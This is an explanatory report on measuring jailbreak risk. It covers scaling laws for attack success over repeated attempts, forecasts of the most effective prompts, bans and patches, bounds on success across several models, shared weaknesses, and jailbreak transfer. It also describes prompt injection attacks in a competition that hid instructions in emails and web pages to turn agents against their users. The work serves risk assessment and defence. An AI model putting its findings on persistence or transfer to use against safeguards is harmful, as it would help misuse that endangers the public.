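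The average in step 4 has an exact form, Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)]. For large N, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), which gives the scaling law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−α), so success rates approach 100 percent faster when α is larger. Feng and colleagues write at one point that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but under their formula it grows slowly.

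#### A worked example

If α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean chance of success per attempt is 0.4/4.4, or about 9 percent, and Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. At N = 100, N^(−0.4) is 0.158, so the unbroken share is 1.69 × 0.158 = 0.27 and the predicted ASR is 73 percent. The table compares the law with the exact Beta calculation and with a model that has the same 9 percent chance of being broken per attempt on every request.

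| Attempts | Same 9% chance on every request | Beta, exact | Beta, scaling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 73% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 96% |

The law's estimate is too low at ten attempts but accurate from 100 upwards. For small N, Feng and colleagues correct the law by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2.

About 30 percent of requests in this example have less than a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, and 12 percent have less than 0.1 percent. An adversary who has failed 100 times at one request has probably chosen a hard one, so the expected chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + 100), or about 0.4 percent.

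#### The anchored estimator

Testers who made n attempts at each request already know ASR@n, so they can start from that measurement and use the fit only to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If ASR@100 is 73 percent and α is 0.4, the unbroken share falls from 27 percent to 27 × 0.1^0.4 = 11 percent at 1,000 attempts, so ASR rises to 89 percent. This version doesn't use β, and starting from a measured ASR corrects for some of the mismatch between the Beta curve and the actual requests. It was the most accurate version when every request got the same number of attempts.

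### How accurate SABER was

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges, on 159 requests from the public benchmark HarmBench. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then used a random sample of 100 of those attempts to predict ASR@1000.

The anchored predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives this figure, while its introduction gives 1.25. The 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, so the introduction seems to contain a slip. The comparison method, which put each request's observed rate into the repeated-attempt formula, was off by 12.04 points. These are four of the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

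| Attack and judge | True ASR@1000 | SABER | From observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Text scrambling, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Text scrambling, general language model | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1, HarmBench classifier | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

The comparison method gives estimates that are too low because it treats every request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. Using the average p gives estimates that are too high. With the averages implied by the fitted curves, it would have predicted almost 100 percent for all 12 combinations, whereas the true rates ranged from 72 to 100 percent.

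SABER's remaining errors were also mostly underestimates, which is the more dangerous direction for a misuse estimate. The largest error was six points, for text scrambling with the general language model as judge. The average error rose to 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request. It was 2.9 points when the researchers used only 40 of the requests. A simulation suggests that testers should write more requests if they can. With 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise at about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

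Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already found that a beta-binomial fit predicted many-attempt success better than earlier methods, on mathematics and programming problems as well as jailbreaks. The most common earlier method fitted a straight line to success rates at small N on logarithmic scales, and sometimes predicted rates above 100 percent. The fitted points aren't independent, because they all come from the same samples, and success rates may not yet follow a power law at small N. Kazdan and colleagues also recommend using most of the attempts on the requests with the fewest successes, since those requests determine the rate at large N.

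This is good evidence that SABER can extend a test about tenfold, for random attempts of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about today's best-defended models, which Feng and colleagues didn't test because of the cost. The accuracy figures also don't measure the judge's mistakes, because the same judge scored both the 100 attempts and the 10,000. For text scrambling on Llama 3.1 8B, the "true" ASR@1000 was 97.6 percent with one judge and 88.0 percent with the other.

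Extrapolating much further from a test is riskier, because a Beta curve has no requests with p exactly zero and so always predicts that ASR@N will eventually reach 100 percent. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the rate will level off below that. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of unbreakable requests, which multiplies the predicted ASR by 1 − π, so a π of 20 percent would cap the rate at 80 percent. But π is partly guesswork, because no finite test can distinguish a request with p of zero from one with p of one in a million. The plain Beta curve fitted the counts acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the poor fit seemed to come from too many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded.

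### Two attacks that swap rank

The SABER tests on GPT-4.1-mini compared simple text scrambling with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text to append to a harmful request. ADV-LLM did better when each got one attempt. By 15 attempts, scrambling was ahead, and at 1,000 its success rate was 92.6 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for ADV-LLM.

The fitted curve for ADV-LLM had an α of 0.16 and an average p of about 27 percent, while the curve for text scrambling had an α of 0.37 and an average p of about 15 percent. Many requests were either easy for ADV-LLM or nearly impossible, so it soon ran out of requests it could break. Scrambling had fewer easy requests but also fewer nearly impossible ones. A red team that picks its attack by one-shot ASR and reports only that attack could seriously understate what an adversary who keeps trying can do.

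### Forecasting from the most effective prompts

SABER keeps the requests fixed and increases the number of attempts at each. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead sample different prompts for the same kind of harmful output and predict how effective the best prompt would be in a much larger sample. A set of 100,000 prompts might contain several that work reliably even if a test of 1,000 contains none.

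The method first estimates each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. It converts p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1/n forecasts the highest score among n prompts, which the method converts back to a probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, justifies using a straight line because it predicts that the top of many different distributions will be close to one on this scale.

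Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. On average it missed by a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. In a smaller, more realistic test on sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

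SABER estimates the share of goals that a persistent adversary can achieve, and its result at large N depends on the hardest requests. The extreme-value forecast instead uses only the most effective prompts, and suits an adversary with one goal and many ways of asking for it. Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one success when the adversary tries each of n prompts once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single prompt works reliably.

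Both methods need many samples if harmful answers are rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that measuring a one-in-100,000 event by plain sampling takes around a million responses. Angell and colleagues cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 by drawing responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them to match the original. This requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most hosted models.

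### Attackers who learn

The repeated-attempt formula has a more general version that doesn't assume a constant p. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt works, p₂ the chance that the second works given that the first failed, and so on. Then:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

This is always true, but it is useful only if testers can estimate each term. Learning raises the later terms, and bans and patches lower them.

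Kazdan and colleagues' method explicitly excludes attacks that adapt to earlier replies, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. How much adaptation helps depends on the attacker. *SIR* (2026) compares two automated attacks on AI agents that operate computers. Both attacks learned from their previous attempts and had ten attempts per task. On the tasks where each eventually succeeded, one succeeded about twice as fast as the other. A value of N therefore means little unless the report also describes how the attacker chooses the next attempt.

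Results by round can be misleading. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attack called TAP, which repeatedly refines its prompts, got 247 of its 477 successes on Fable 5 at the first step and few new ones by the third. This slowdown could mean that refinement adds little, but it could also occur if p stayed constant for each request, because attacks on the easy requests would succeed first and leave the hard ones. To tell these explanations apart, testers would have to compare refined attempts with the same number of fresh ones on the same requests.

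### Bans and patches

A provider that bans accounts limits how many attempts an adversary gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability b. An adversary who keeps trying has a p/[p + (1 − p)b] chance of succeeding before being banned. With p at 1 percent and b at 5 percent, this is about 17 percent, whereas without bans it would approach 100 percent as attempts increased. An adversary with five accounts has about a 60 percent chance if the provider doesn't link the accounts.

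Limits on attempts help most where attacks need many attempts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that capping attempts made the stronger models in its tests considerably more robust but did little for weaker ones. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss models, most of the attack's improvement came between 10 and 50 attempts. A provider could prevent that improvement on a hosted model by stopping the attacker after 10 attempts. But the gpt-oss models are open-weight, so nobody can impose a cap or a ban on someone running a downloaded copy.

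Patching a known jailbreak partway through a campaign has a similar effect, since it can reduce p for that jailbreak to nearly zero. An ASR@1000 measured in one afternoon may therefore be too high for an adversary who spreads 1,000 attempts over several months. It may also be too low if better jailbreaks appear in the meantime. For an open-weight model, only the risk of underestimating matters, because users can keep the old version.

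### Attacks that nobody tried

Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of a particular attack, model, judge and set of requests. On GPT-4.1-mini alone, the fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across attacks and judges. More attempts with one attack make its estimate more precise, but they don't show how a different attack would perform.

Extreme-value forecasts have the same weakness. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

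They trace one cause to rare kinds of input. In a separate experiment, models had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts came from an especially strong attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to the 44 prompts described only the ordinary ones. A better fitting method would not have helped if success on ordinary prompts is a poor predictor of success on the rare kind.

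Angell and colleagues got more encouraging results when they predicted the highest risk among unseen prompts, but their test was easier. They randomly split rewordings of the same requests between the test set and the set to be predicted, so both contained the same kinds of prompt.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all direct requests but complied when given one short piece of jailbreak text. A curve fitted to the direct requests could not have predicted this. A predicted ASR@N is best read as an estimate for more attempts of the kinds already tested. It does not cover an adversary who knows a better jailbreak and may need only one attempt.

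## Combining success probabilities across models

An adversary who can reach several models has a separate chance of success with each, and the next step is to combine these into one figure. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that each model gives adequate help to the same adversary with the same goal. These are one-shot rates if the adversary makes one attempt per model, or rates over many attempts, such as a predicted ASR@N, if the adversary is more persistent.

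If four models have success probabilities of 30, 10, 2 and 1 percent, the chance of success on at least one of them is between 30 and 43 percent. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the models' failures overlap, which can't be determined from the four rates alone.

### Bounds that hold whatever the overlap

Suppose the rates come from 100 requests, of which the models answer 30, 10, 2 and 1. An adversary who tries every model gets answers to at least 30 requests, and to exactly 30 if the first model answers every request that the others answer. The adversary gets answers to at most 30 + 10 + 2 + 1 = 43 requests, which happens if no two models answer the same request. Any overlap brings the total below 43, because the sum counts a shared request more than once.

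The same reasoning works for probabilities. Success somewhere includes success on any particular model, so it is at least as likely as success on the weakest one. It is also no more likely than the sum of the separate chances, a result known as Boole's inequality or the union bound. Since no probability exceeds 1:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(success on at least one model) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

No formula can narrow these bounds using the rates alone, because both extremes are possible with the same rates.

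When the rates sum to less than 1, the gap between the bounds equals the sum of all the rates except the largest, which is 13 percentage points in the example. The gap is small if one model is much weaker than the rest, and large if many models have similar rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* shows both patterns. It gives success rates per attempt on the same three models for a persuasion attack that makes a single attempt without feedback and for TAP, an attack that refines its prompts.

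| Attack | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 7.63% | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% | 11.05% |
| TAP | 8.75% | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% | 22.29% |

For persuasion, Fable 5.1 accounts for most of the risk, and the bounds are less than four points apart. For TAP, the lower bound is only about a point higher than for persuasion, but the upper bound is twice as high because all three models contribute.

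The bounds become nearly useless when there are many similar models. For 20 models with a 2 percent success rate each, the bounds are 2 and 40 percent, and for 50 such models they are 2 and 100 percent. If developers all brought their models to a similar low rate, ecosystem-level risk would be harder to estimate from per-model tests than it is when one model is clearly the weakest.

The lower bound assumes that the adversary puts as much effort into attacking the weakest model as the testers did. It can be too high for an adversary who doesn't know which model is weakest and spreads a limited budget over all of them. The upper bound still holds in that case, because less effort on a model can only lower the chance of success there.

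### The formula for independent models

For a given adversary, models are independent if learning that some of them refused doesn't change the chance that another will help. In the example, the first model answers 30 requests and refuses 70. Under independence, the second answers 10 percent of those 70, which adds 7. The third answers 2 percent of the remaining 63, and the fourth answers 1 percent of what is left. Together, the four models answer 38.9 of the 100 requests.

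It is quicker to calculate the chance that every model holds. Model i holds with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the chances multiply if the models are independent, so:

P(success on at least one model) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here the product is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.611, and subtracting it from 1 gives 38.9 percent again. This is the repeated-attempt formula with a different probability for each model instead of one probability for every attempt.

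Wrongly assuming independence can make the estimate much too high, but only moderately too low. For the 20 models at 2 percent, the formula gives 33 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 40 percent.

The limit on underestimation applies to any set of rates. Let s be the sum of the rates. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the chance that every model holds is at most e^(−s), and the independence figure is at least 1 − e^(−s). That is at least 0.63 × s when s is 1 or less, and more than 0.63 when s is larger. The independence figure is therefore at least 63 percent of the upper bound, so the true value is at most about 1.6 times the independence figure.

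Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, measured the combined rate directly. They attacked groups of small open-weight models, tailoring the attack to each model, and counted the share of harmful requests on which at least one model gave a harmful answer. The table compares some of their results with the combined rates that the models' separate rates would give. SmoothLLM, RobustKV and VLGuard are safeguards the researchers added to the models.

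| Group | Highest single rate | Measured, at least one model | Independence formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 46.2% | 75.0% | 81.5% | 100% |
| The same four with SmoothLLM | 26.9% | 46.1% | 54.2% | 70.1% |
| The same four with RobustKV | 24.6% | 37.3% | 45.4% | 54.8% |
| Four models that accept images, with VLGuard | 22.6% | 36.2% | 52.0% | 66.6% |
| Two sizes of LLaVA 1.6 | 34.3% | 38.9% | 45.3% | 51.0% |

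In the first row, testing only the weakest model would have missed more than a third of the requests that an adversary could get answered. For the two LLaVA models, which are closely related, the second model added less than five points.

The measured figure was below the independence figure in all 18 of the paper's main comparisons, as one would expect if the same requests are hard for different models. The models are old and small, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones. But the results are a good reason not to treat independence as a neutral default.

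### The effect of unequal models

The four rates in the example average 10.75 percent. If every model had that rate and they were independent, the chance of success on at least one model would be 1 − 0.8925⁴, or 36.5 percent. With the actual, unequal rates, it is 38.9 percent.

For a fixed average success rate, the chance that at least one of two independent models gives help is lowest when their rates are equal. If each model has a 10 percent success rate, both give help 1 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. If the rates are 20 and 0 percent, the models never both give help, and the chance is 20 percent. Equal rates make it most likely that both models help with the same request, and the second success gains the adversary nothing.

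The general proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For any n non-negative numbers, the nth root of their product is at most their ordinary average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are the same. Let qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ be the chance that model i holds, and let p̄ be the average success probability. Then:

(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n) ≤ (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)/n = 1 − p̄

Raising both sides to the power n and subtracting each from 1 reverses the inequality:

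1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

The left side is the chance of success on at least one of the actual models, and the right side is the same chance for n models that all have the average success rate. So if a report gives only the average rate and the number of models, the right side is a lower bound on the ecosystem success probability, provided the models are independent.

The effect is modest in the example and tiny when all the rates are small. For the persuasion attack above, it is about a tenth of a percentage point. Inequality has a larger effect on the lower bound, and that effect doesn't require independence. The lower bound is 10.75 percent for four models at 10.75 percent each and 30 percent for the unequal four. The upper bound is 43 percent in both cases.

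This is consistent with the earlier result that variation between requests lowers the chance of success over many attempts. A person with one goal can switch from a strong model to a weak one, but the difficulty of the goal stays the same however many attempts they make.

### Three things called a maximum

A "maximum" or "worst-case" success rate across models may refer to any of three quantities. This table gives the chance that each of two models answers each of two requests. The last column assumes that the two models' results on each request are independent.

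| | Model A | Model B | Better model for the request | At least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 64% |
| Request 2 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 30% | 55% | 62% |

The highest per-model rate is 40 percent, the average success rate for an adversary who uses only model A, the weaker model overall. The best result on each request averages 55 percent, the rate for an adversary who knows which model to use for each request and tries only that one. The chance of at least one success is 62 percent for an adversary who tries both models. Only this third quantity is the ecosystem success probability. The second quantity is always at least as high as the first, and the third is always at least as high as the second.

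The second and third are the same if the table records actual outcomes, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, because the best result on a request is then 1 exactly when at least one model gave help. Xiang and colleagues calculated their combined rates this way, which may explain why people confuse the two. They differ when the entries are probabilities or rates over repeated attempts.

The first quantity can be far below the other two. In a parallel case, Maple and colleagues ran PAIR attacks on Mistral 7B using three persuasion styles. After one round, the styles had succeeded on 19, 17 and 24 percent of requests, and at least one of them had succeeded on 48 percent. In a small test, the highest observed rate also tends to be too high, because chance has often raised the top model's result.

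The example also shows why the independence formula should be applied to each request separately, before averaging, when the data allow it. Applying it to the two models' average success rates gives 1 − 0.60 × 0.70, or 58 percent, but the correct figure is 62 percent. If model B's two rates were swapped, so that request 1 was the easier one for both models, the averages would stay the same but the correct figure would fall to 54 percent.

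### The weakest-link analogy

In engineering, a series system works only if every part works. If the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces this formula to the German team that built the V-1 missile during the Second World War. Safeguards across an ecosystem have the same structure, since they stop an attacker only if every model resists the attack. The independence formula is one minus the reliability of a series system whose parts have reliabilities of 1 − pᵢ.

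A series system can be much less reliable than any of its parts. In the four-model example, the weakest model holds 70 percent of the time, but the chance that all four hold is 61 percent. If a hundred independent models each held 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them held would be only 37 percent.

Economists use "weakest link" for a slightly different rule. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied goods that a whole community shares. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest of its members' contributions, as when each person supplies one link of a chain. In the example, this rule gives 30 percent because only the weakest model counts, while the engineers' product rule gives 38.9 percent. The economists' rule corresponds to complete overlap between the models' failures and the product rule to independence, so anyone who calls the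 ecosystem a weakest-link system should say which rule they mean.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the economic version to computer security. One illustration is a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Each person who maintains the system weighs the benefit of reliability against the cost of effort. Nobody does more than the person who does least, because the extra effort would not improve reliability. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the level for everyone. If costs vary, a larger group tends to be less reliable, because it is more likely to include somebody with a very high cost of effort.

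*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which is about systems of interacting AI agents, argues that compliance by the major actors is not enough under weakest-link conditions. Regulators usually concentrate on the most influential firms, which would leave the weakest part untouched. Varian shows that holding parties liable only when they fall below a required level of care can bring everyone up to the best level for society. The Minimal Standard for Safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also sets a floor, based on defences that some developers already use, but it carries no liability.

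The analogy is good for explaining why one careless developer can undo the work of several careful ones. It is a poor guide in other respects:

- Varian's model predicts that everyone will make the same effort. FAR.AI's hundredfold spread in the cost of breaking four models doesn't fit this, presumably because developers also protect their own reputations and customers.
- Parts of a machine usually fail by accident, whereas an adversary can look for the weakest model and reuse whatever worked on the last one.
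- A machine needs every part each time it runs. An adversary may try only two or three models, and a badly protected one that this person never tries doesn't affect their chance of success.
- A model that is easy to jailbreak but too limited to give adequate help is not a weak link for that goal.

An adversary can also succeed without getting past any model's safeguards by splitting a task among several models, as in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, so even the upper bound may be too low.

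### Choosing between bounds and a point estimate

Analysts should calculate the bounds first, since this requires only the per-model rates and is often enough to make a decision. In the four-model example, the risk is between 30 and 43 percent, so the bounds already show that it is above a threshold of 20 percent and below one of 50 percent. How the models' failures overlap matters only for a threshold between 30 and 43 percent. Even then, if the per-model rates are uncertain by more than the 13 points between the bounds, measuring the weakest models more accurately will probably help more than finding a better way to combine the rates.

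If the gap matters, the analyst should calculate a point estimate from an outcome matrix, as the share of relevant requests on which at least one model gave adequate help. Without a matrix, the analyst should report both bounds and label the independence figure as a scenario. That figure should be the headline estimate only if there is some evidence that the models fail independently. Anyone who needs a single cautious number can use the upper bound, which is only slightly above the independence figure when the models' success rates add up to a small total.

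## Measuring and modelling weaknesses that models share

For two models, one number captures how much their failures overlap. Pick a request at random from a test, and let p_A and p_B be the chances that model A and model B help with it. If the models are independent, both help with probability p_A × p_B. The covariance, Cov, is the actual chance that both help minus that product. Adding p_A and p_B counts the requests that both models answer twice, so the chance that at least one model helps is the sum minus the chance that both do:

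P(A or B) = p_A + p_B − p_A p_B − Cov

The covariance is positive when the models tend to help with the same requests, and it then lowers the chance that at least one of them helps. Suppose each model helps 20 percent of the time:

| Pattern | Both help | Cov | At least one helps | B helps after A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each helps 40% of the time on the same half of requests, never on the rest | 8% | +4 points | 32% | 15% |
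| Independent | 4% | 0 | 36% | 20% |
| Each helps 40% of the time, but on different halves | 0% | −4 points | 40% | 25% |

In the first row, at least one model helps with 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64 percent of the requests in the weak half and none of the others, which averages 32 percent. When models share weaknesses, a refusal from A suggests that the request is hard for B too, so trying B is less worthwhile. The figure is still above the lower bound of 20 percent because B gives the adversary a second chance.

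Researchers often report a correlation instead, which is the covariance divided by √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)], but it is easy to misread. In the first row, the two models have exactly the same weak spots, yet the correlation is only 0.25 because chance decides which requests each model answers within the weak half. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that unequal rates also limit the correlation. If A answers 30 percent of requests and B answers 1 percent, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.15, even if A answers everything that B does. For misuse estimates, it is better to report the covariance or the share of requests that both models answered.

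### More than two models

Let pᵢ(x) be the chance that model i helps with request x. Applying the independence formula to each request and then averaging gives:

P(success on at least one model) = average over x of [1 − (1 − p₁(x))(1 − p₂(x))…(1 − pₙ(x))]

The models need to be independent only for a given request. Shared difficulty is represented by the probabilities, which can rise and fall together across requests. If attack strength also varies, x should stand for a request-attack pair, because a strong attack can raise every model's probability at once. If the adversary's goal is known, only the terms for that goal matter.

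With three or more models, the covariances between pairs are not enough to calculate how many requests at least one model answers. Suppose a test has four requests. Model A answers requests 1 and 2, and model B answers 1 and 3. If model C answers 1 and 4, the three models together answer all four. If C answers 2 and 3 instead, they answer only three. In both cases, each model answers half the requests and each pair has exactly one in common, so every covariance is zero. The covariances help explain the overlap, but they can't replace a direct count from the outcome matrix.

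### Lessons from software diversity

Software engineers studied this problem decades ago. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, in the hope that the versions won't all fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers then ran each version on a million random inputs.

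Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the versions failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. Programmers who had never spoken to each other made the same subtle mistakes. For instance, more than one tested whether three points lie on a line by checking the angle between them, but overlooked one of the two angles that qualify.

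The versions' failures overlapped, producing ten times as many joint failures as independence would predict. This was bad for designers, who need some or most of the versions to be right. But the overlap also reduced the number of inputs on which at least one version failed, which is the number that matters to an attacker who needs only one failure. There were 16,461 such inputs, 13 percent fewer than the roughly 18,835 that independence would predict.

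Two mathematical models explain the result, both of which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) defined the difficulty of an input, θ(x), as the chance that a randomly developed program fails on it. They assumed that teams work so independently that, on any given input, one program's failure has no bearing on another's. Even then, the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is:

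P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so independently developed programs do not fail independently. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034 percent of inputs, but in the example they both fail on 0.37 percent, over 100 times as many.

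Littlewood and Miller (1989) let each development method have its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance, and it can be negative if inputs hard for one method are easy for the other. They calculated a positive covariance from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from a rather contrived experiment. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions rather than assume it.

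Both statistical models apply to AI safeguards if "fails on input x" is replaced with "helps with request x". Under the Eckhardt–Lee assumptions, the chance that at least one of n models helps is the average of 1 − (1 − θ(x))ⁿ over requests. This has the same form as the chance of success in n attempts at one model, and it rises slowly with n for the same reason. In the earlier example of 20 models with a 2 percent success rate each, assuming independence gave a 33 percent chance. If instead every model helps 20 percent of the time with the same tenth of requests and never with the rest, the chance is just under 10 percent. Adding more models would barely raise it, because at least one of the 20 already helps with almost every request in that tenth.

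The Littlewood–Miller version probably fits better when developers use different kinds of safeguard. A model that relies on refusal training may well have different weak spots from one that relies on a separate classifier. That difference would benefit designers of a two-version system, but it would also benefit a person looking for any one model that helps, provided the success rates stay the same.

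### When shared weakness helps an attacker

For the same per-model success rates, shared weaknesses make a jailbreak less likely to work on at least one model but more likely to work on many at once. Suppose a new jailbreak has a 10 percent chance of working on each of ten models. If the models are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that it works on at least one of them and a one in ten billion chance that it works on all ten. If the models all share the same weakness, both chances are 10 percent. The expected number of broken models is one in either case.

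Which of these is worse depends on what the attacker needs:

| Threat | What matters | Effect of shared weakness, at the same per-model rates |
|---|---|---|
| One person needs one answer, from any model | Chance that at least one model helps | Lower risk |
| A person needs several models, to divide up a task or to carry on after a ban | Chance that several models help | Usually higher risk |
| Many people copy a published jailbreak | How many models it opens at once | Same average, but a higher chance of a very large failure |
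| A company uses one model to check another | Chance that both fail | Higher risk |

The ecosystem success probability applies to the threat in the top row, and ignoring shared weaknesses usually makes it too high. For the other threats, ignoring shared weaknesses makes the estimate too low or hides the worst case, so a government planning for a widely copied jailbreak should not be reassured by one person's low chance of success.

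The comparison also holds the per-model rates fixed, but transfer can change them. An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. An adversary can develop an attack on an open-weight model, where nobody can ban them, and then use it on a hosted model. Their chance of success on the hosted model may be much higher than in a test that left out attacks developed elsewhere. The identity above remains correct, but p_B must be the success rate for an adversary who has such attacks.

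### How often attacks transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what determines whether jailbreaks transfer between 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 inputs, and sampled ten responses to each input from every model. A judge scored each response for being harmful and helpful. An input's strength on a model was the average of its ten scores, and its success was the highest of them.

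They also measured how similarly two models represent text. They fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the model's internal activity, and checked how many neighbours the two models shared. The more similar two models were, the better an input's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

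Jailbreaks might transfer between similar models because those models had similar safety training, so the researchers also changed the similarity directly. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless instructions (distillation). The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from zero to one, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is good evidence that similarity causes some of the transfer, though it comes from only three pairs of fairly small models. If the result holds for hosted models, a provider that watches only for harmful requests would not notice an adversary training an imitator this way.

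Some kinds of attack hardly transfer between models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations, the numbers into which it converts the input. They consider two networks that give identical outputs but represent the input differently internally. Any input that fools one must fool the other, but a change to the internal numbers generally has the same effect on both only if their representations line up, which is very unlikely by chance in a large network.

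Experiments fitted this account. The researchers attacked eight language models by optimizing strings of internal numbers that no user could type. These attacks worked on the models they were made for and almost never on others. By contrast, text attacks optimized on two models that accept images had success rates from 0 to 100 percent on 14 others, and tended to do better on those built on the same language model. Earlier studies had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models. These jailbreaks behave like the internal attacks, probably because models that accept images convert them directly into internal numbers. An outcome matrix for one kind of attack may therefore be a poor guide to overlap under another.

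#### Results from competitions

Red-teaming competitions provide attacks that people wrote under realistic incentives. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacks hid instructions in emails, files or web pages to make an AI agent act against its user, so they are related to misuse jailbreaks but not identical to them. The organizers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models.

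Attacks transferred far better from robust models to weaker ones than in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest, succeeded 0 percent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, similarly reports that attacks discovered on models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred better than others, and warns that AI systems could fail together.

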